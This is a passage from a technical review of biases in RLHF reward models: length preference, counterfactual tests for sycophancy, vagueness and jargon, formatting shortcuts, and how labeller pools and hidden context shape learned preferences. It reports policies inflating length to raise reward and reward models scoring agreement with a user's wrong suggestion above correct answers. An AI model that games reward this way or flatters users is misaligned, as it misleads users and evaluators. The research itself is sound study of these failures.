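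Singhal and colleagues then trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and asked how much of the rise in reward came from writing more. They sorted responses from before and after training into groups 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared the average reward within each group. If group $b$ contains $n_b$ responses in total, the gain that length does not explain is

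$$\frac{\sum_b n_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\text{before}}\big)}{\sum_b n_b}.$$

On WebGPT this came to 0.02, out of a total gain of 0.82. That is the source of the often-repeated 2%.

This number is less reliable than it looks because WebGPT responses more than doubled in length, so few length groups contained responses from both before and after training. In a second run, Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL coefficient to 0.12, which kept responses at around 120 tokens. The total reward gain was 0.20, and 15% of it remained within length groups. This still attributes most of the gain to length, but the method also credits length with anything that tends to come with it. If longer answers contain more useful detail, the method counts the reward for that detail as reward for length.

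### A reward that only counts words

If learned reward models mostly measure length, a reward that measures nothing else should work about as well. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with the formula

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when the response is exactly $L$ tokens long. They set $L$ to 156, 250 and 120 for the three datasets. Simulated labellers, which were OpenAI models, then compared the trained policies' answers with the starting policy's answers on 500 prompts.

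| Win rate against the starting policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight responses, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The first two rows are nearly identical. The simulated labellers may have had some bias towards length, but they were not simply counting words. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while responses from the policy trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. So training for length changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. Padding and repetition are improbable under the starting policy, so the easiest way to write more without a large penalty might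 be to add description. When they removed the penalty, the win rate on RLCD dropped from 64% to 51%, which fits this explanation.

This experiment casts doubt on the evaluation as well as the reward models. A formula with no information about labellers' preferences nearly matched the policy's 58% win rate, so that win rate is weak evidence that the policy had learned what labellers want.

### Removing the pattern from the data

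Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to the reward model's training data. The most direct was to balance it by discarding pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer response won as often as it lost. Another was to keep only pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, in case easy examples were corrupting the rest.

The third change added 25% more data by "random pairing". In each new record, a prompt's own *rejected* response was labelled as preferred to a *chosen* response from another prompt. The aim was to make the model's score depend on whether the response fits the prompt.

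| Training data | WebGPT accuracy, correlation | Stack accuracy, correlation | RLCD accuracy, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced for length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on two datasets, but on WebGPT the resulting reward model was barely more accurate than chance. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because longer responses still won more often in the test set and balancing shrinks the training set. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, so making longer responses win and lose equally often in the training data doesn't guarantee a model that is neutral about length. Perhaps the model had learned another feature, such as the amount of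 detail, that correlates with length in new responses.

Random pairing did best, with lower correlations and no loss of accuracy. Singhal and colleagues note that it doesn't target length, but it probably still weakens the link between length and preference. Chosen responses are longer on average in all three datasets, and every new record labels a formerly chosen response as rejected. The extra data would therefore contain many cases in which the shorter response wins.

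Balancing the data had inconsistent effects on policies. With the balanced Stack data, the policy wrote shorter answers than the starting policy (148 tokens, down from 203) and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy. On RLCD, the policy from balanced data won 44%.

They also tried changing the policy training instead of the reward model, by raising the KL coefficient, discarding long outputs, subtracting a length penalty, or rescaling the rewards. Responses generally grew less than under ordinary PPO, but they still grew in every setting. Discarding or penalising long outputs often made training fail. On WebGPT, rescaling cut responses from 230 tokens to 128, and simulated labellers still preferred the resulting policy to the ordinary one in 49% of comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that penalties can also push the policy towards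 another fault, such as overconfidence.

To see how the length rule arises, Singhal and colleagues followed individual training pairs over five passes through the data and averaged each pair's score difference (chosen minus rejected) over the last four. Most pairs stayed near zero, so the model never learned to predict them with any confidence. The chosen response was usually the longer one in pairs with a large positive difference, and the shorter one in pairs with a large negative difference, where the model was confidently wrong. The model's confident errors therefore followed the length rule just as its confident successes did. This pattern, which HANS also revealed in classifiers, is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the overall correlation.

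A reward model can also learn to favour short responses. One trained on preferences about harmlessness gave scores that had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, probably because refusals are short and often harmless. Training a policy on that model didn't lengthen responses, although the outputs eventually began to look strange in other ways. Direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a separate reward model, also lengthened responses on all three datasets, including from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT.

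### When a longer answer is better

Unlike the grass in photos of cows, length can be a relevant feature. People asking how to install a boiler generally want more than a sentence. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that the right length depends on the request, so not every effect of length is an error, and that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate by ignoring this. Their method varies the influence of length with the prompt.

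No uniform correction can fix a reward model that applies one length bonus to prompts that call for different amounts of detail. Suppose half of the prompts call for detail, and on these the longer response wins 80% of the time. The other half call for brevity, and the longer response wins 30% of the time. Over the whole dataset it wins 55% of the time, so a reward model with one length bonus for all prompts would learn a bonus of about 0.20 in log-odds. The correct bonuses are 1.39 for the first half and −0.85 for the second. Setting the bonus to zero would bring it slightly closer to the correct value for the second half but further from the correct value for the first.

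Evaluation has the same difficulty. AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic test, has a language model compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Policies could raise their win rate by writing more, so Dubois and colleagues (2024) introduced a correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices,

$$P(\text{policy wins}) = \sigma\big(\text{policy effect} + \text{length effect} + \text{prompt effect}\big),$$

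and then set the length effect to zero. The result estimates how often the policy would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The regression can remove only what it attributes to length, and if a policy's longer answers are better because they include more, some of that merit may go too.

Raw and length-controlled win rates can move in opposite directions. Shinoda and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter reward model to choose training pairs for a Llama 3 policy, once with its ordinary scores and once with a penalty for each character. With the penalty, the policy's answers were 28% shorter. The policy's length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%, while its raw win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. Someone reporting only one of these rates could call the penalty a success or a failure, depending on which they chose. Reporting both shows how much the result depends on length,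 but not how long the answers should have been.

To find that out, researchers need to vary length while holding content fixed, and ask both people and models which version they prefer. Kim, Oh and Lee build training pairs on this principle in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* to separate content quality from verbosity, and the same method works as a test.

### Counterfactual pairs for five features

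In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran such a test for length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many general statements instead of a few specific ones).

To make counterfactual pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o add the feature to each response and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, because rewriting also changes the wording in small ways, and a reward model might respond to those changes instead of the feature. Both versions have been rewritten, so ideally they differ only in the feature.

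They made 100 pairs for each feature. Real questions from the public chatbot site Arena supplied the prompts for length, structure and jargon. For sycophancy they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness they used research questions about language processing. Three labellers judged every pair, and the majority decided. (The labellers for vagueness were the researchers themselves, since the questions needed expertise.)

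The study reports two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature gets the higher score. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice differs from the majority's. They answer different questions. If a model picks the altered version at rate $m$ and people pick it at rate $h$, and the two sets of choices are unrelated, they will disagree at the rate

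$$m(1-h) + h(1-m).$$

With $m = h = 0.5$ that is 50%, even though the skews match perfectly.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models that had all learned from the same collection, Skywork. On average the model's choice differed from the majority's in 39.4% of pairs. The features fall into rather different groups:

- **Length and vagueness.** The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people only 33.7%. They preferred the vague version about 61% of the time, again well above the rate for people, and disagreed with the majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs.
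- **Jargon.** The reward models chose it 47.5% of the time and people 20.9%. The models were close to indifferent, while people disliked it.
- **Structure.** Both chose the structured version about 90% of the time and disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. Unrelated choices at those rates would disagree on about 19%, so much of the agreement comes from the fact that both nearly always picked the list.
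- **Sycophancy.** The reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs. They shared people's overall taste without matching them very well on particular cases.

Language models acting as judges behaved differently on the last feature. Three commercial models, including GPT-4o, chose the sycophantic version 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. (Labellers may have their own reasons for favouring agreement, which bear on what their choices measure.)

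Bharadwaj and colleagues correlated the amount of each feature with the choices made by a reward model and by people. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The average hides people's strong liking for structure, but it shows that the models as a group lean towards these features more than people do.

### Did the models exaggerate their training data?

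To find out why reward models favored some features more than people did, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. They conclude that reward models turn small imbalances like these into much stronger preferences.

For jargon, this explanation doesn't quite fit the reported numbers. The reward models chose jargon 47.5% of the time, less than its 54.4% success rate in training. People's choices, however, differed between the training data and the counterfactual pairs. In ordinary data, technical terms often come with expertise, and a labeller may choose the expert answer in spite of them. In a counterfactual pair, the expertise is the same on both sides and only the terms differ. So, in the terms of the toy model, the reward models seem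 to have roughly copied the preference in their training data rather than exaggerated it, and that data gave a misleading picture of how people feel about jargon itself.

Length and vagueness are more likely cases of exaggeration. Their correlation with labels in the training data was about the same as their correlation with people's choices in the test, yet the models' preferences went in the opposite direction. Still, an average over 2,500 varied pairs could hide a group of prompts in which longer answers won easily.

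The human figures are also noisy. With 100 pairs, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points in each direction. The labellers also didn't agree very well. Bharadwaj and colleagues drop ties, then score agreement as 1 when all three labellers concur and two-thirds when only two do. Three people choosing at random between two responses would average 75% on this measure, or a little less if they could also answer "tie", as these labellers could. Actual agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, compared with 85.7% for vagueness. The majority's verdict on a single length pair is therefore nearly worthless, and much of the "miscalibration" on length and sycophancy may be noise in the labels. The overall skew is more reliable, because the noise partly averages out and a rate of 33.7% is too far from 50% to be chance.

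### Teaching the model with counterfactual pairs

The same technique can produce training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues selected pairs from the Skywork data in which neither response had the feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response while keeping the chosen response as the preferred one. They then trained each reward model further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For the structure and jargon features, they also mixed in a few ordinary examples.

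| Feature | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, hardly changed. But only the effects in the first two rows are clearly distinguishable from zero. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the models' preference for the longer version from 60.1% to 45.2%, much closer to the human figure. Miscalibration for length barely improved, but this is less worrying than it seems because the labellers agreed so little about length.

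The rise for structure, if it is real, is plausibly due to the new counterfactual pairs, which always put the feature in the losing response. A model trained on these pairs learns that the feature is bad, when the aim was to teach it that the feature is irrelevant, or good only where it helps. This does little harm if people dislike the feature, as they do jargon. But the models already matched people's taste for structure, and the training pulled them away from it. An obvious improvement would be to add pairs in which the *better* response has the feature. HANS was balanced in this way, since word overlap gave the right answer in half of its examples.

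### Reward models in 2026

Developers have reduced length bias in newer reward models, and in some cases have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models and one older one on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they took a wrong solution and a correct one of similar length, then had a language model rewrite the correct one to be two to three times as long. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often at either length.

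| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats wrong one | Verbose correct solution beats wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The older model could distinguish answers by length but not at all by correctness. The newer models have the opposite bias, favoring short answers. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that the developers curated to remove the preference for long answers, and they connect it with the overcorrection that Bu and colleagues describe.

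Some of the penalty may be deserved, because the rewrites were deliberately padded and a labeller might well mark them down for it. The rewriting may also have introduced errors. But a padded correct solution to a mathematics problem is still better than a wrong one, and the AllenAI model scored 56.2%, which is not far above chance.

The same four models give *higher* scores to longer responses across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. This is consistent with the earlier result because longer responses to varied prompts often contain more content, while the rewritten solutions contained only more words. Responses to the same prompt allow a better comparison with Singhal and colleagues. With 64 candidates for each prompt, the absolute correlation between reward and length averaged 0.10 across the five models, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 they reported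 in 2023. The studies used different prompts and policies, but a gap that wide probably reflects a real improvement.

Other surface features have had less attention, and reward models still respond to them. Fein and colleagues put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and compared them with wrong answers stated plainly. The hedge lowered the reward models' accuracy at picking the correct answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. A reward model might reasonably score a plain correct answer above a hedged one, but it should also score a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the four newer models did so only 2% to 28% of the time.

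The sycophancy test used questions that a reward model had answered correctly, with a user's wrong suggestion added to the prompt. The five models then scored agreement with the user higher between 24% and 63% of the time. This is more troubling than the result from Bharadwaj and colleagues, because these questions had right answers that the models had already identified. Bharadwaj and colleagues used prompts about opinions, and agreeing with someone about modern art may be mere politeness.

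Formatting remains a problem in newly trained reward models. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, pairs a correct response with a flawed one and varies the style of each separately. The correct response has the more elaborate style in "easy" comparisons, the styles match in "normal" ones, and the flawed response has the more elaborate style in "hard" ones. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models in the ordinary way on HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset that Nvidia also uses. The model with 4 billion parameters scored 91.3% on easy comparisons, 74.4% on normal ones and 41.3% on hard ones, and the model with 8 billion scored 90.3%, 76.6% and 49.8%.

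These figures allow a rough comparison of the effects of correctness and style. In log odds, the smaller model's easy and hard scores are 2.35 and −0.35. If the two effects simply add up, correctness contributes the midpoint, 1.00, and style contributes half the distance between the scores, 1.35. This assumption seems reasonable, since it predicts 1.00 for matched styles and the observed value is 1.07. Style therefore outweighed correctness for this model, as a hard score in the low forties implies. For the larger model the two effects are about equal, at 1.11 and 1.12. These values summarize the benchmark and are not actual reward differences, because accuracy averages over pairs of very different difficulty.

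Liu and colleagues also used counterfactual rewrites to find training pairs on which the model relied on style, and gave those pairs less weight. The reward model got worse when they computed the weights before training, but improved when they recomputed them throughout training. We would expect this if whether the model takes a shortcut on a pair depends on the model's current state and not just on the pair.

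*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026), from an overlapping team, tested five publicly available reward models on three sets of difficult comparisons. The models averaged 52.5% on the hard part of RM-Bench and 67.0% on JudgeBiasBench, another test of surface biases. They averaged only 32.8% on a set of Arena votes in which style conflicts with the preferred response.

The last figure does not by itself show that reward models exaggerate people's taste for formatting. Suppose that people choose the more heavily formatted response 65% of the time and nothing else distinguishes the pairs. The most accurate model would always predict the formatted response, and it would score zero on a set made up only of the exceptions. A model can therefore score below 50% on such a set even if it has correctly learned what people generally prefer. RM-Bench is less open to this problem because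 correctness decides which response should win. The differences between models are more informative, since all five were tested on the same Arena pairs. Scores ranged from 20.3% for a model built on Mistral to 50.7% for one built on InternLM2, so reward models do not inevitably learn to rely heavily on style.

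## Who the labellers are and how their judgements vary

Preference data contain patterns that come from the people who made the choices, as well as from features of the responses such as length and formatting. Research on classifiers found that people leave such patterns both in the examples they write and in their judgements of other people's text.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets written by crowd workers: MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. When they added the writer's ID to every example, the model's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could be chance. The ID has no bearing on the science or logic being tested, so the model must have used it to exploit the writer's habits.

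Geva and colleagues then tested models on writers whose work was missing from the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for five groups of such writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size. On the other two datasets, models did worse on only about half of the groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MultiNLI. The unseen writers might have written harder examples, so the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training set. Accuracy on the rest of that writer's examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which difficulty can't explain, and hardly changed on MultiNLI. MultiNLI has 380 writers and about 400,000 examples, while OpenBookQA has 84 writers and 5,457 examples, 24% of them written by one person.

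Labellers of preference data mostly don't write the responses, so a closer precedent is a task in which people only judge. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were, and measured their beliefs with questionnaires. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs gave anti-Black posts lower ratings for racism (a correlation of −0.57), as did conservatives (−0.44). In a second study, which was closer to ordinary labelling, 173 participants rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The link with racist beliefs had the same direction but looked much weaker. Conservative participants were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as offensive or racist, while participants' race made no detectable difference to those ratings.

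The evidence that a classifier learned one group's view is weaker. Sap and colleagues compared annotators' ratings with the scores of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot.

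### Random error and shared bias

If five labellers each err independently 30% of the time, their majority is wrong only when at least three of them err on the same pair:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.3^3\,0.7^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.3^4\,0.7 + 0.3^5 \approx 0.16.$$

With 25 labellers the figure is below 2%. Voting does not reduce an error that all of them share, because the majority makes it as often as each labeller does. Voting can even make a shared tendency worse. Suppose a confident tone misleads people on some pairs, so that each labeller picks the wrong response 70% of the time. The majority of five is then wrong 84% of the time.

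Random errors also do limited harm to a reward model that learns from single labels. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the choices are flipped at random, a true preference rate $p$ becomes

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\epsilon)\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

With a true preference rate of $p = 0.90$ and a label-flip rate of $\epsilon = 0.30$, the recorded preference rate is 0.66 and the learned score difference falls from 2.20 to 0.66. The score difference keeps its sign as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped.

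Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, using four preference datasets and reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs. As the share rose, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, as the formula implies. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. Shen and colleagues conclude that accuracy is unaffected until 30% to 40% are flipped, but this understates the loss, because guessing already scores 50%. A model that falls from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

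Still, reward models evidently tolerate a lot of random error. The result is little evidence about how they handle a bias that labellers share, because the model cannot learn a rule from flips that favour neither longer answers nor politer ones. If every pair in which the shorter response won were flipped, the model could learn to prefer longer responses.

Developers often report how frequently labellers agree, but this figure cannot reveal shared bias either, because labellers who shared a mistaken taste would agree more often. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's report on ChatGPT's predecessor, InstructGPT, gives an agreement rate of 72.6% for the labellers who produced the training data. If every pair had one right choice and labellers missed it independently, an error rate of about 16% would produce that figure, but so would many combinations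 of carelessness and settled disagreement.

### Two groups and one score

Unlike random error, consistent disagreement between groups of labellers makes the result depend on who is in the pool. If one group prefers answer A to answer B 90% of the time and a second group prefers it 20% of the time, the overall preference for A depends on how many of the labels come from each group.

| Pool (group one / group two) | Preference for A | Learned score difference, A minus B |
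|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62% | 0.49 |
| 40 / 60 | 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48% | −0.08 |
| 0 / 100 | 20% | −1.39 |

The sign of the score difference flips between the second and third rows, even though nobody changes their mind or makes a mistake. It flips when group one's share falls below about 43%. More labels from the same pool would only estimate that pool's rate more precisely.

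A difference of 0.49 means a mild preference for A, but the first group strongly prefers A and the second strongly prefers B, so neither middle score reflects any labeller's view. The reward model would learn the same 0.49 if every labeller mildly preferred A.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context: anything that affects the choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. The labeller's identity is one example, and the instructions they followed are another. Their main theorem describes how a Bradley–Terry reward model combines choices made in different hidden contexts. If the data compare every pair of responses equally often and the model is flexible enough, it ranks responses by their Borda count,

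$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b),$$

which is the average rate at which labellers prefer response $a$ to the alternatives in the set $\mathcal{A}$. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives candidates points according to their rank.

This rule can give the lower score to the response that most labellers prefer. Suppose that 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, an average of 60%. B wins only 40% of its comparisons with A but all of those with C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B above A by about 0.31. That difference implies that 58% of labellers prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A. If C had not been in the dataset, A would have scored higher than B. The learned preference therefore depends on which responses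 developers chose to compare, as well as on which labellers they asked.

The rule also ignores how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Suppose that these students are 80% of users, and that mentioning the grant leaves each of them 1 unit worse off and everyone else 10 units better off. Mentioning it then produces an average gain of $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ units per user, but answers that mention it lose 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to penalise them.

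A better algorithm can't fully fix this, because the choices don't record the 10 and the 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons with hidden context are not always enough to recover the ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited data. They also prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the reward model does rank responses by average benefit. The ranking can be wrong when people disagree more about some responses than others, which is surely the usual case for politics, religion or medical advice.

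The theorem is idealised, because real datasets contain one or two comparisons per prompt, not every pair, and a neural network has to generalise across prompts. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also found an effect of hidden context in a real dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Labellers were told to choose the more helpful response in half of its comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The combined data don't show which instruction applied. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on all the data, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

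| Training data | Scores the harmful answer above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is a compromise that matches neither set of instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models that output a range of scores for each response instead of one number. In one version, the response accounted for 89% of the variation in score on the helpfulness half and 77% on the harmlessness half, but only 53% on the combined data, so the conflict was visible in the scores even though the models were given no information about it. A second version scored the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of cases when responses were judged by the bottom of their range, with helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%.

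Ordinary reward models often don't give small score differences to pairs that divide people, though they should. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) trained reward models on two datasets with several labels per pair, and found that they predicted similar score differences whether or not the labellers agreed. This happened even when the training data included every individual label and not just the majority's. Shen and colleagues found a related sign of overconfidence when they flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, which roughly halved the gap between predicted and actual win rates.

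Developers could try to give the reward model the context by describing the user's taste in the prompt. But on *RMGAP*, the best of 24 reward models scored the response that suited the prompt above the other three only 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Who labelled the well-known datasets

The early datasets relied on small pools of labellers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, using a screening test for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful text. *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) reprints a voluntary survey of them, in which 47.4% (9 of 19) were aged 25 to 34, 52.6% (10) had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification and 36.8% (7) had a master's. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project, reports a survey of 21 labellers, who were disproportionately White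 and American.

Anthropic sent most of its high-priority labelling for HH-RLHF to a group of about 30 people. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly half of them came from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, and these workers supplied 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. They were paid by the task, which encouraged quick conversations. So about 15 people produced most of that group's data. The same concentration appears in Anthropic's collection of attacks on chatbots, where, as *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports, about 50 of some 300 workers wrote 80% of the attacks. (Attacks are prompts, so this is closer to the writing that Geva and colleagues studied than to choosing.)

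A small pool of labellers can be unrepresentative by chance. Suppose 60% of the public belongs to group one in the two-group example. If a developer recruits 15 people at random and gives them equal amounts of work, group one will fall below the critical 43% in about 10% of draws, and the reward model will learn the opposite of the public's preference. With 40 people, this happens in about 2% of draws. Actual recruitment is not random, and a crowdwork site's regular users may differ from the public in ways that hiring more of them won't fix.

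OpenAI checked whether its policy suited people outside the pool of training labellers. It hired a second group who produced no training data and took no screening test. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the training labellers did. But both groups came from the same vendors, so the check tested generalisation to similar people, which is a much weaker test than using people recruited in another way.

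Whether an unrepresentative pool is a fault depends on what the labellers are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes several possible roles. If labellers extend the designers' own judgement, one should expect the pool to resemble the designers, and complaints about representation are misplaced. If labellers have authority to decide how the system behaves on behalf of the people it affects, representation is a matter of fairness. If their judgements are evidence about something else, such as whether advice is safe, variety should help mainly because people with different backgrounds are less likely to share the same mistake. The paper also separates diversity from representation. A pool with a few people from every group is diverse, but a group with 2% of the votes has about 2% of the influence on a single Bradley–Terry score.

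### What happens when the pool changes

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built PRISM, one of the two datasets in the memorisation study by Verhoeven and colleagues, to make these differences visible (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples of about 300 each from Britain and the United States that roughly match the census. Each participant completed a survey about their background and how they wanted language models to behave, then held conversations with models on topics they chose, some explicitly about values or controversies. Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines about what makes a good response, and they told the models to keep answers to 50 words so that length would not drive the ratings.

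The ranking of the 21 models changed with the sample. Compared with the overall ranking, Palm 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of these regional shifts may be chance, because random samples of 100 people also gave noisy rankings and the top ten models were fairly evenly matched. The ranking also depended on the topic, so a regional difference may reflect what people asked as well as what they liked. Disagreement persisted when Kirk and colleagues looked at groups of nearly identical prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants had all asked whether God exists.

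In a second analysis, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of people, had each group choose its favourite model by average rating, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Larger groups chose better models. When only men chose, the model suited the American sample as a whole less well than when a representative group chose. When 100 White people chose, the average rating across the whole sample was slightly higher than when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-White participants were worse off. Even the most popular model was the American participants' favourite at most 45% of the time when shown alongside three random others.

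These groups were choosing among finished models, and no model was trained on their choices. The analysis therefore shows how a pool's tastes affect which model is chosen, but not how strongly a reward model would learn those tastes. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on responses to prompts about gender. They then used direct preference optimisation to train separate policies on equal numbers of ratings from different groups, and repeated this with seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

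| Training feedback compared | Measured on | Difference between the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences are small, though too large to be due to chance. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. Labellers within each group also disagreed a good deal, so a policy trained on women's ratings did not learn a view that women in general share.

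Conservative and Black participants rated the responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, yet the policies trained on their ratings scored lower. One possible reason is that labellers who give most responses high marks provide less contrast to learn from. The policies' scores came from GPT-4o mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time but may have applied a different standard of emotional awareness from the participants. The groups also rated different samples from a common set of 1,761 prompt and response pairs, with about three ratings per pair, so they did not rate exactly the same items. The result is still evidence that changing the pool of labellers changes the trained policy.

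How the ratings were combined mattered more than who gave them. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when Ali and colleagues kept every rating and by 0.229 when they averaged the ratings for each pair, but by only 0.158 when they took a majority vote. Keeping every rating produces more training examples, but averaging worked nearly as well without them, which suggests that they were not the main reason for the larger reductions. A majority vote gives a 3–2 split and a 5–0 split the same label, and the policy evidently benefited when the training data preserved that difference.

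### Whose opinions the scores match

Another way to study the pool of labellers is to compare a finished reward model with opinion surveys. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) did this with seven open reward models and 493 questions from American public opinion polls. She used each model to score every possible answer as a response to the question, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the percentage of each demographic group that chose each answer.

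The match between reward models and people varied more from model to model than from group to group. On a similar test with PRISM, the models' match with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the seven models tended to match the same groups best and worst, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the poll questions. They best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Adding a description of the target group to the prompt did not reliably move the scores towards that group's views.

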